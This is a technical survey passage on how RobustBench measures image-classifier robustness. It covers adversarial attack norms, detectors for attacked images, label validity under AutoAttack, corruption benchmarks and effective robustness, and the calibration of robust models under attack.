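ℓ1 attacks are a harder test for networks trained under other norms. An ℓ1 attack tends to concentrate its changes on a few values, while an ℓ∞ attack spreads small changes over the whole image. Liang and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects a network mainly against the patterns it was trained on. They tested two ImageNet-100 networks, one trained on ℓ2 attacks and the other on attacks limited by perceptual distance, a method its developers had presented as a defence against unseen attacks. Both networks had 0% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1,200.

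That budget was about three times the median smallest ℓ1 change that fooled the perceptually trained network, which Liang and colleagues measured at about 400. Under ℓ∞ the median was about 7/255, well above RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. A score of 0% therefore partly reflects how much the attacker was allowed to change, though the network is clearly not robust to all attacks.

When an attacker can choose between norms, the relevant figure is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that for leading CIFAR-10 models this worst-case accuracy is 23.5 points below the average across kinds of attack. The same paper summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, though this result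 depends heavily on the strongest attacks included. RobustBench keeps a separate leaderboard for each norm, so a rank on one is not evidence of robustness in general.

### Are the attacked pictures easy to detect?

Some critics argue that 8/255 is too large because software can recognise the altered pictures. Lorenz and colleagues built a detector that uses only the picture. It applies a Fourier transform to each colour channel, which breaks the channel down into wave patterns from coarse to fine, and records the strength of each pattern. A simple classifier, trained on clean and attacked pictures, then decides whether the picture has been altered. In their 2021 tests on ordinary, undefended networks, AutoAttack and the detector had these results:

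| Budget | CIFAR-10: attack succeeds | CIFAR-10: detector misses | ImageNet: attack succeeds | ImageNet: detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 100% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 99.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 96.9% | 42.0% |

At 8/255, the detector caught every attacked CIFAR-10 picture and 99.3% of the attacked ImageNet ones, but these rates leave out false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues also give F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, those scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and about 29% of clean ImageNet ones. A second version, which also examines the network's internal responses, caught 98.7% of the ImageNet attacks and wrongly flagged about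 5% of clean ImageNet pictures, by the same calculation.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) used these findings to argue against the leaderboard in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They call AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because a simple detector would catch nearly all of its images in practice. They also argue that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. When they doubled the width of ImageNet images from 32 to 64 pixels, the share of AutoAttack images that the detector missed fell from 11.0% to 4.3%.

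The usual reply is that an attacker who knows about the detector can adapt to it. The tests support this, because even attacks that didn't try to evade the detector often got past it. On ImageNet, the attacker could have used a budget of 1/255, which still fooled the network on 99.9% of pictures and got past the detector almost half the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 53% of the pictures made with DeepFool and 43% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both are older attacks that look for the smallest change, and both fooled the network every time. An adaptive attack would search for changes that fool both the network and the detector, and many earlier defences that looked strong failed against such attacks.

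DeepFool's changes are hard to detect partly because a small change is enough to fool an undefended network. Adversarial training forces the attacker to make larger changes, so a detector might be more useful in front of a robust network. The 2021 paper lists that combination as an open question, along with how the detector would cope with new attacks. The result on picture size also concerns how easily a detector spots attacks on undefended networks, so it gives no evidence that the order of robust models changes at higher resolution.

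### When the attack changes the right answer

A more serious problem with a budget of 8/255 is that some attacked pictures may no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the leading CIFAR-10 model, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 and rated their confidence as low or high. The three researchers then labelled the clean originals.

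On average, the people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 on 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently made the picture look like something else. In the others, the judges could not make out a clear object.

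From these results, they calculated that average human accuracy on all 10,000 pictures would be 90.46% if people labeled the other 7,371 correctly. That is close to the ceiling the same paper predicts for ever larger networks. They also calculated that removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371/9,273).

The assumption about the 7,371 pictures makes the human figure an upper estimate. The judges never saw those pictures, and people make some mistakes even on easy ones. If the judges had been right on 97% of the 7,371, the overall figure would be 88.2%. The human figure also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people.

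Some of the pictures were hard to classify even before the attack. The network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 unaltered pictures. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so they also mislabelled 11% to 15% of the originals, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the effect of the attack, since people saw the attacked versions first and could have recognised some of the originals.

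Three judges from one research team are also too few to settle how many pictures are invalid. A stricter or looser rule, or different judges, would change the count of 727. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and put some pictures in an online quiz so that more people could judge them. Some support comes from other work they cite, in which small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution ImageNet pictures also fooled people.

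Even if all 727 judgements are right, the model's robust accuracy against changes that preserve the label could be anywhere from 73.71% to 80.98%, so 79.49% does not measure it. AutoAttack keeps one successful change per picture, and a different change within the budget might fool the network while leaving the object recognisable. If the network got a picture wrong before the attack, no change is needed. The score stays at 73.71% if such a change exists for all 727 pictures, and rises to 80.98% if it exists for none, because the network should then get credit for all of them.

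The correction would also differ from model to model, because AutoAttack creates new pictures for each one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Invalid pictures may therefore lower the scores of the best models the most. People would have to judge the attacked pictures separately for every entry, so RobustBench can't fix this by deleting 727 pictures from the test set.

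## What does accuracy on corrupted images show?

RobustBench also ranks models by their accuracy on pictures with everyday damage. The pictures come from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by running image-editing software over the usual test images. They used 15 types of damage, which they call corruptions:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise and impulse noise.
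- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to severe, so every test image has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test networks on corruptions they haven't seen. They provide four extra types, such as speckle noise, for use during development.

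This test has no attacker. Software corrupts the images without using the network, so every network is tested on the same images. One pass through them (750,000 images for CIFAR-10-C) gives the exact average accuracy. RobustBench lists this average under the heading "robust accuracy", but "corrupted accuracy" is a clearer name.

### Mean and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, mislabels 92.3% of ImageNet-C pictures with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with changed brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is:

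CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. Relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

This compares how much the damage adds to each model's errors. The two measures disagree about AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet-50, on pixelated pictures:

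| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error on pixelated pictures | 71.8% | 55.3% |
| Increase in points | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| Corruption error | 100% | 77% |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 111% |

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on pixelated pictures, so its corruption error is lower. But pixelation adds more errors to ResNet-50's total than to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is higher. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for classifying pixelated pictures.

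The same can happen with averages over all 15 types. ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7% versus 84.7%) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0% versus 103.9%). Relative mCE is a poor way to choose a model, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label gets a perfect 0%, even though its mCE would be about 129%, worse than AlexNet's.

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the relative measure to test whether newer networks were more robust or just more accurate. Since relative mCE did not improve from AlexNet to ResNet-50, they concluded that higher clean accuracy explained most of the fall in mCE. One exception was DenseNet-121, which makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% versus 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4%) and a lower relative mCE (92.8%).

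### What a plain average can hide

RobustBench uses neither measure. It averages accuracy over all types and severities, so each of the 75 combinations has equal weight and a failure on one of them barely changes the score. In the software's documentation, Croce and colleagues test four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest fog:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy in heaviest fog |
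|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Robust WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Robust WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 31.1% |

All three robust networks do far worse than the vanilla one. The robust WideResNet-28-10 is 43.3 points behind the vanilla network of the same architecture, but this gap lowers its average over the 75 combinations by only about 0.6 points. Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across CIFAR-10-C, so the average could mislead a buyer who needed a classifier for foggy roads. Such failures can be found in a file RobustBench publishes with CIFAR-10 results for each corruption type and severity, but the leaderboard shows only the average.

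Because the corruptions are public and never change, developers can also prepare for them. One CIFAR-10 entry, with 85.04% corrupted accuracy, was trained on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test corruptions. RobustBench points this out in a note but still ranks the entry. In 2022, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C, RobustBench added ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 more realistic corruptions that account for the scene's three-dimensional layout. The leaderboard still sorts models by their ImageNet-C results.

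### Does training against attacks help?

RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C board has three pairs of networks that differ mainly in the attacks used to train them. All six are WideResNet-70-16s, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 or an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, extra data, ℓ2 | 95.74% | 88.23% | 7.5 |
| 2021, extra data, ℓ∞ | 92.23% | 82.82% | 9.4 |
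| 2020, extra data, ℓ2 | 94.74% | 87.68% | 7.1 |
| 2020, extra data, ℓ∞ | 91.10% | 81.84% | 9.3 |
| 2020, CIFAR-10 only, ℓ2 | 90.90% | 84.90% | 6.0 |
| 2020, CIFAR-10 only, ℓ∞ | 85.29% | 76.37% | 8.9 |
| Vanilla WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 73.46% | 21.3 |

The ℓ2-trained network is more accurate on corrupted images in every pair, by 5.4 to 8.5 points, partly because it also has higher clean accuracy. Every adversarially trained network in the table loses less than half as much accuracy as the vanilla one. Even the ℓ∞-trained network with 85.29% clean accuracy is more accurate on corrupted images than the vanilla network. The vanilla network is smaller, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

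Other methods do better still. The best ℓ2-trained network ranks 12th of 23 and the best ℓ∞-trained one 18th. The leader, an ensemble of heavily pruned networks, correctly classifies 96.56% of clean images and 92.78% of corrupted ones. Many other high-ranking entries were trained on randomly edited images.

The result for ImageNet is less favourable. RobustBench's ImageNet-C leaderboard has only one network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy is 68.64% on clean images and 36.09% on corrupted ones, compared with 76.72% and 39.48% for a standard ResNet-50. The robust network loses fewer points but is still less accurate on corrupted images, where the leading entry reaches 67.55%.

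Croce and colleagues also compared many networks from the Model Zoo on CIFAR-10-C and on two sets of new photographs with the CIFAR-10 labels. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on all three. But they often had higher clean accuracy too, which could explain part of the difference.

### Clean accuracy as a predictor

Clean accuracy strongly predicts accuracy on many kinds of changed data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. Every model did worse on the new photographs, but among 78 ordinary models, clean accuracy predicted the new accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. (r² measures how well a line fits the points, from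 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect fit.) On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports similar lines on other datasets, including satellite photographs. Neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line. Training for longer, or on more pictures of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not off it.

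The relation holds for some corruptions but not others. For CIFAR-10 networks, r² was 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for brightness, but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise that was independent from pixel to pixel. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, r² rose to 0.93. The relation also failed on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that scored 95% on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

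*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make models with higher clean accuracy do worse on shifted data.

### Effective robustness

If more accurate models do better on new pictures anyway, a higher score there doesn't show that a defence has made a model more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as the gain beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

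ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test set. β is the prediction from a line fitted to the accuracies of ordinary models, after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)).

In their paper, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new pictures, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy usually get 66% on the new pictures, and those with 90% get 78%, then model A's effective robustness is +9 points and model B's is −2, even though model B is slightly more accurate on the new pictures.

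A defence can also raise effective robustness by lowering clean accuracy, so Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness. It is the accuracy on changed pictures with the defence minus the accuracy without it. (It is unrelated to relative corruption error.) Their tests on short runs of video frames, where a model has to label even the hardest frame correctly, show why both measures are needed. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video dataset. But among ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points.

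Few defences helped with new photographs. On ImageNetV2 and similar datasets, the main gains among accurate models were small and came from training on much more data. One network trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the line, while another trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. Adversarial training did help on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one adversarially trained network had 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness.

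A high place on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard is weak evidence that a model will do unusually well on photographs from a new source. Effective robustness measures how much better a model does than expected. Across the models with a defence or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. For attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

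### Why attacks break the relation

Clean accuracy doesn't predict robust accuracy in this way, since adversarial training usually raises one at the expense of the other.

Miller and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Inputs with labels +1 and −1 are scattered around two centres in d dimensions. In the changed data, the distance between the centres is α times as large, the scatter is γ times as large, and the centres also move along a random direction. If d is large, a linear classifier's accuracy follows this rule closely:

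Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(50%) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(97.7%) is about 2. With α/γ = 0.7, clean accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% become 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%, and the classifiers keep their order.

The random movement, like random noise, has little effect because it runs almost parallel to the classifier's boundary. An attacker would move the inputs straight towards the boundary, so two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can have very different accuracies under attack.

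The same model may explain why independent pixel noise is an exception. Pixel values in real images vary much more along some directions than others, but this noise adds the same amount of variation along every direction. Classifiers with equal clean accuracy can therefore lose different amounts of accuracy under the noise, depending on which directions they use.

### Large pretrained models

Many current vision models train on a huge collection of pictures before adapting to a particular task. This pretraining could move them off the line, because the collection may contain pictures like those in the changed test set. The effect varied in the 2021 experiments of Miller and colleagues. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line for a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set. Two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from pictures with captions,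 were slightly above it without any CIFAR-10 training. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, pretrained networks followed a different line.

More recently, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 ImageNet models, including many pretrained on larger datasets. It measured corruption robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. Models trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, had higher clean accuracy than those trained on the usual 1,000 classes and kept a larger share of that accuracy on corrupted images. Vision-language models were fairly robust to changes of style, such as sketches.

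So clean and corrupted accuracy still rise together when models train on more data. This doesn't show whether large pretrained models are more robust than their clean accuracy predicts, because the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps on corrupted images also rises along an ordinary line. In the example with α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy keeps 91% of that accuracy on corrupted images, and one with 99% keeps 96%, although both have an effective robustness of zero.

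## What does accuracy hide about a model's confidence?

A classifier gives each label a probability, and the probability of the label it chooses is its confidence. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy do not take confidence into account, so a mistake at 51% confidence counts the same as a mistake at 99.9%.

A model has good calibration if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Researchers usually measure the disagreement with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N predictions into bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

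ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. Croce and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins for RobustBench models. A model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where it is lower. The absolute value hides which of the two applies, so some researchers also report a signed version.

Suppose that three invented models each label 900 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and 600 under attack:

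| Model | Confidence on clean pictures | ECE | Errors with confidence below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on 800 pictures (760 right), 70% on 200 (140 right) | 0% | 60 of 100 |
| B | 99% on all 1,000 (900 right) | 9% | 0 of 100 |
| C | 90% on all 1,000 (900 right) | 0% | 0 of 100 |

If a person checks every picture that a model labels with less than 80% confidence, they will check 200 of model A's pictures, including 60 of its 100 errors. They will check none of model B's pictures, and model B is 99% confident in every error. Model C is perfectly calibrated but helps the person no more than model B does, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

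A second measure, AUROC, reflects this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.72, and models B and C score 0.5, the same as guessing.

The right measure of a model's confidence depends on how the confidence is used. If a wrong label costs 20 times as much as a human check, a picture is worth checking when its chance of error is above 5%. A reviewer can apply this rule by checking every picture with confidence below 95%, but only if the model is well calibrated. If the reviewer instead always checks the 200 least confident pictures, the confidence scores only need to rank the pictures correctly by their chance of error.

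Confidence also matters in systems that combine networks, such as MixedNUTS, and in systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low, which RobustBench does not rank. Calibration makes no difference if software uses only the label, for instance to sort photographs into folders.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of the network's raw scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

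pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

If a network gives three labels scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top label has a probability of 67% at temperature T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. An overconfident network therefore needs a T above 1, and an underconfident one a T below 1. Developers usually choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out images. Croce and colleagues instead tried a fine grid of values and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

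Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T. This changes no labels, so clean accuracy and true robust accuracy stay exactly the same. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that certificates don't change either, for networks with a known Lipschitz constant L. In these networks, an ℓ2 change of size r to the picture can move the list of scores by at most L · r. The label is then provably safe up to a change of size m/(√2 · L), where m is the correct label's lead over the next-highest score. Temperature scaling divides both m and L by T, so this size stays the same.

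A single temperature T can't correct a network that is overconfident about some kinds of images and underconfident about others, an objection raised in *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026).

### Most robust models are underconfident

Croce and colleagues measured the calibration of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models on clean images. The ℓ∞-robust models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 21%, compared with 4% for the vanilla model, and most were underconfident. The only overconfident models were the vanilla one and one trained to maximise the distance between inputs and the decision boundary.

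The highest ECE was 70%. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, an underconfident model with that ECE has an average confidence of at most 30% but labels at least 70% of the pictures correctly. The developers of the 70% model had normalised its internal features and final weights, which changes the scale of its scores. Much of such an error comes from the scale alone, and temperature scaling can correct that part. Across the ℓ∞ models, temperature scaling removed most, but not all, of the gap to the vanilla model.

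Models trained against ℓ2 attacks were also mostly underconfident and worse calibrated than the vanilla model, with two exceptions. One had an ECE of 1.41% before temperature scaling, compared with 3.71% for the vanilla model. Another had an ECE of 1.00% after scaling, compared with 1.11% for the vanilla model.

Newer robust models show the same pattern. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measured the signed error of 15 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Fourteen were underconfident, by 9 to 39 percentage points. Two of the networks have almost the same accuracies, but one (93.73% clean, 64.20% robust) was overconfident by 1 point and the other (93.69% clean, 63.89% robust) was underconfident by 15.

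Ledda and colleagues explain the underconfidence with a simple model of a task with two labels. Let z be the true probability of label A for some picture, and α the probability that the network gives it. With unlimited data, ordinary training reaches its lowest loss at α = z, which is perfect calibration. In adversarial training, an attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is correct by some amount β, so the average loss becomes:

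−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to 50% than z is. If z is 90% and β is 0.2, the best confidence for the network is 74%. This is lower than z because the network trains on pictures that an attack has pushed towards the other label.

This derivation assumes unlimited data and an attacker whose β stays fixed, and real adversarial training can turn out differently. Chiron and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

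| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 0.28% | 4.72% | Overconfident |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.99% | 61.88% | 7.67% | Overconfident |
| Fixed L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 23.02% | Underconfident |
| Fixed L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 5.51% | Overconfident |
| LiST | 86.59% | 43.29% | 0.79% | Nearly balanced |
| LiST with a larger margin | 76.93% | 53.04% | 1.17% | Nearly balanced |

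Here adversarial training made the network more overconfident than ordinary training did. Overfitting to the training pictures may be the reason.

Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, uses the temperature T to adjust the limit on L during training. After each pass through the data, it finds the best T on a held-out tenth of the training images and divides the limit by T. This lowers the limit when the model is overconfident and raises it when the model is underconfident, until T settles near 1. In their experiments, L settled at about 35 from very different starting points.

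LiST has about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training and a tenth of its ECE, but its robust accuracy is 18.6 points lower. Chiron and colleagues compared the networks without temperature scaling, which might have lowered the adversarially trained network's ECE without reducing its robust accuracy. The main advantage of LiST is that its networks also have certificates.

### Less overconfident but worse calibrated

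*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict RobustBench's results. The researchers compared 71 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architectures, and trained the ordinary CIFAR networks themselves without extra data. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, though not always better calibrated on clean images.

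Both statements can be true because Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence on wrong answers only:

- Overconfidence is the average confidence when the model is wrong.
- Underconfidence is the average of one minus the confidence when the model is right.

A model that lowers its confidence on everything reduces its overconfidence, which is its average confidence when wrong, but worsens its expected calibration error (ECE). In an invented example, an ordinary network is right 95% of the time, with an average confidence of 99% when right and 85% when wrong. A robust network is right 87% of the time, with an average confidence of 70% when right and 45% when wrong. The robust network's overconfidence is 40 points lower. But its average confidence over all pictures is 66.8%, about 20 points below its accuracy, while the ordinary network's is 98.3%, only 3.3 points above its accuracy. ECE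 is never smaller than this difference, so the robust network has the worse calibration.

The ECE figures that Grabinski and colleagues published for clean CIFAR-10 images, 67% for ordinary networks and 19% for robust ones, don't fit this explanation. The 19% is close to RobustBench's 21%, but the 67% can't be an ordinary ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate, about 5% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The paper's formula also allows versions of ECE that give large gaps more weight, including one that reports only the largest gap in any bin, so the figures may come from one of those. RobustBench's 4% is the more credible number for ordinary networks.

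On ImageNet, the effect depends on which models researchers compare. Hesse and colleagues tested 11 pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained models, including newer architectures, and found slightly worse calibration after adversarial training. Their error measure, which combines ECE with a variant of it, rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all 326 of their models, calibration did not correlate significantly with robustness to attacks.

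When Hesse and colleagues used only three older networks similar to those of Grabinski and colleagues, adversarial training appeared to help, cutting average ECE from 27% to 9%. But a single network may account for the drop. They also report an average ECE of 4% for five ordinary ResNets, including two of the three architectures. If they used the same trained networks both times, the third must have an ECE of at least 62%.

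### Confidence under attack

For an ordinary network under attack, confidence is worse than useless. Grabinski and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, giving these AUROC values for CIFAR-10 networks with the WideResNet-28-10 architecture:

| Training | Clean pictures | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
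| Adversarial, with learnable activation functions | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On clean pictures, the ordinary network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the robust networks' confidence does. Under PGD its AUROC falls below 0.5, so its wrong answers usually have higher confidence than its right ones. The robust networks have a higher AUROC under attack than on clean pictures.

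The figures for Square Attack probably make every network look better than it is. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the picture just across the decision boundary, where confidence is low. An attacker who also wanted a confident mistake could continue. Grabinski and colleagues also suspect that robust models have adapted to the gradient attacks used in their training. On pictures with simulated colour changes, such as fog and altered contrast, confidence predicted errors less well for robust networks than for ordinary ones.

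Some newer work reports calibration under attack alongside robust accuracy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) proposes a method for training CLIP to resist attacks and tests it with AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255. The method had higher robust accuracy and lower ECE under attack than the methods it was compared with.

### Attacks on confidence itself

Ledda and colleagues describe an attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that lowers a network's confidence when it is right and raises it when it is wrong, without changing the predicted label. Confidence in a correct label could fall from 95% to 40%, or confidence in a wrong one rise from 40% to 95%, and both clean and robust accuracy would stay the same. In a hospital, lower confidence in correct diagnoses could give doctors many unnecessary checks to do, while higher confidence in a wrong diagnosis could mean that nobody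 checks it.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 RobustBench models with two simpler attacks. One pushes the probabilities towards equality to lower confidence, and the other pushes the predicted label's probability towards 1. Each ran for 150 steps of PGD with the leaderboard's usual ℓ∞ budgets. Four of the results, in percentage points of underconfidence or overconfidence, were:

| Network | Robust accuracy | No attack | Attack to lower confidence | Attack to raise confidence |
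|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 27 under | 39 under | 20 under |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 9 under | 22 under | 6 over |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 16 under | 27 under | 7 under |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 29.22% | 6 under | 20 under | 20 over |

Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also protects confidence, so special defences may be unnecessary. Part of that protection comes from underconfidence. For the first network, the attack that raises confidence reduces the calibration error from 27 points to 20. Correcting the underconfidence with temperature scaling would remove this part of the protection.

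Ledda and colleagues' ranking of the models has a related weakness. It ranks a model higher when there is a smaller gap between the highest and lowest uncertainty that an attacker can produce, so a network that always gave every label the same probability would come first. In the actual CIFAR-10 ranking, a ResNet-18 with 52.48% robust accuracy and very low confidence came second, ahead of a network with 71.07%. The network based on differential equations came first, but the researchers mark its result as unreliable because its gradients mislead attacks.

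High robust accuracy limits how far an attack can lower confidence. With two labels, confidence can reach 50% only at the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't change the label can't push confidence that low. The limit is much weaker with ten labels, because the top label can remain on top with a probability just above 10%. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on an adversarially trained model's uncertainty exposed poor calibration, even though the model appeared robust to standard attacks.

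A Lipschitz constant L gives a guarantee against every such attack. An ℓ2 change of size ε can alter the difference between any two scores by at most √2 · L · ε, so if p is the probability of some label, its odds p/(1 − p) can change by at most a factor of e^(√2 · L · ε). At ε = 36/255, one of the budgets Chiron and colleagues use, the factor is 1.22 for L = 1, so a probability of 50% must stay between 45% and 55%. For L = 35, about where LiST settled, the factor is more than 1,000, and the guarantee allows a fall from 90% to below 1%. The network with the tight guarantee is also the one with 63.14% clean accuracy and severe underconfidence.

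Given such a confidence range for every image and certificates for the labels, one can bound the difference between average confidence and accuracy under any allowed attack. Bounding the expected calibration error (ECE) is harder, because an attack can also move images between confidence bins.

### Pictures that fit none of the labels

A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose one of its ten labels even for a picture of a house number. Ideally its confidence would be low enough for a simple threshold to catch the picture. Croce and colleagues tested this with pictures from CIFAR-100, a house-number dataset and a collection of textures. The ℓ∞-robust models were generally worse than the vanilla model at telling these pictures from CIFAR-10 ones, while ℓ2-robust models were about as good. One ℓ2 model did better than the vanilla model because its developers had also trained it for this task.

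An attacker can also make a network treat an unfamiliar picture as familiar by raising its confidence in that picture. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 800 from similar classes not in CIFAR-10 and used the network's uncertainty to separate them. Attacking the 800 pictures at 8/255 lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.67 for one robust WideResNet-70-16. For a WideResNet-28-10 with slightly higher clean accuracy, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so that network was usually more certain about the attacked pictures than about the CIFAR-10 ones.

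### Extreme confidence can look like robustness

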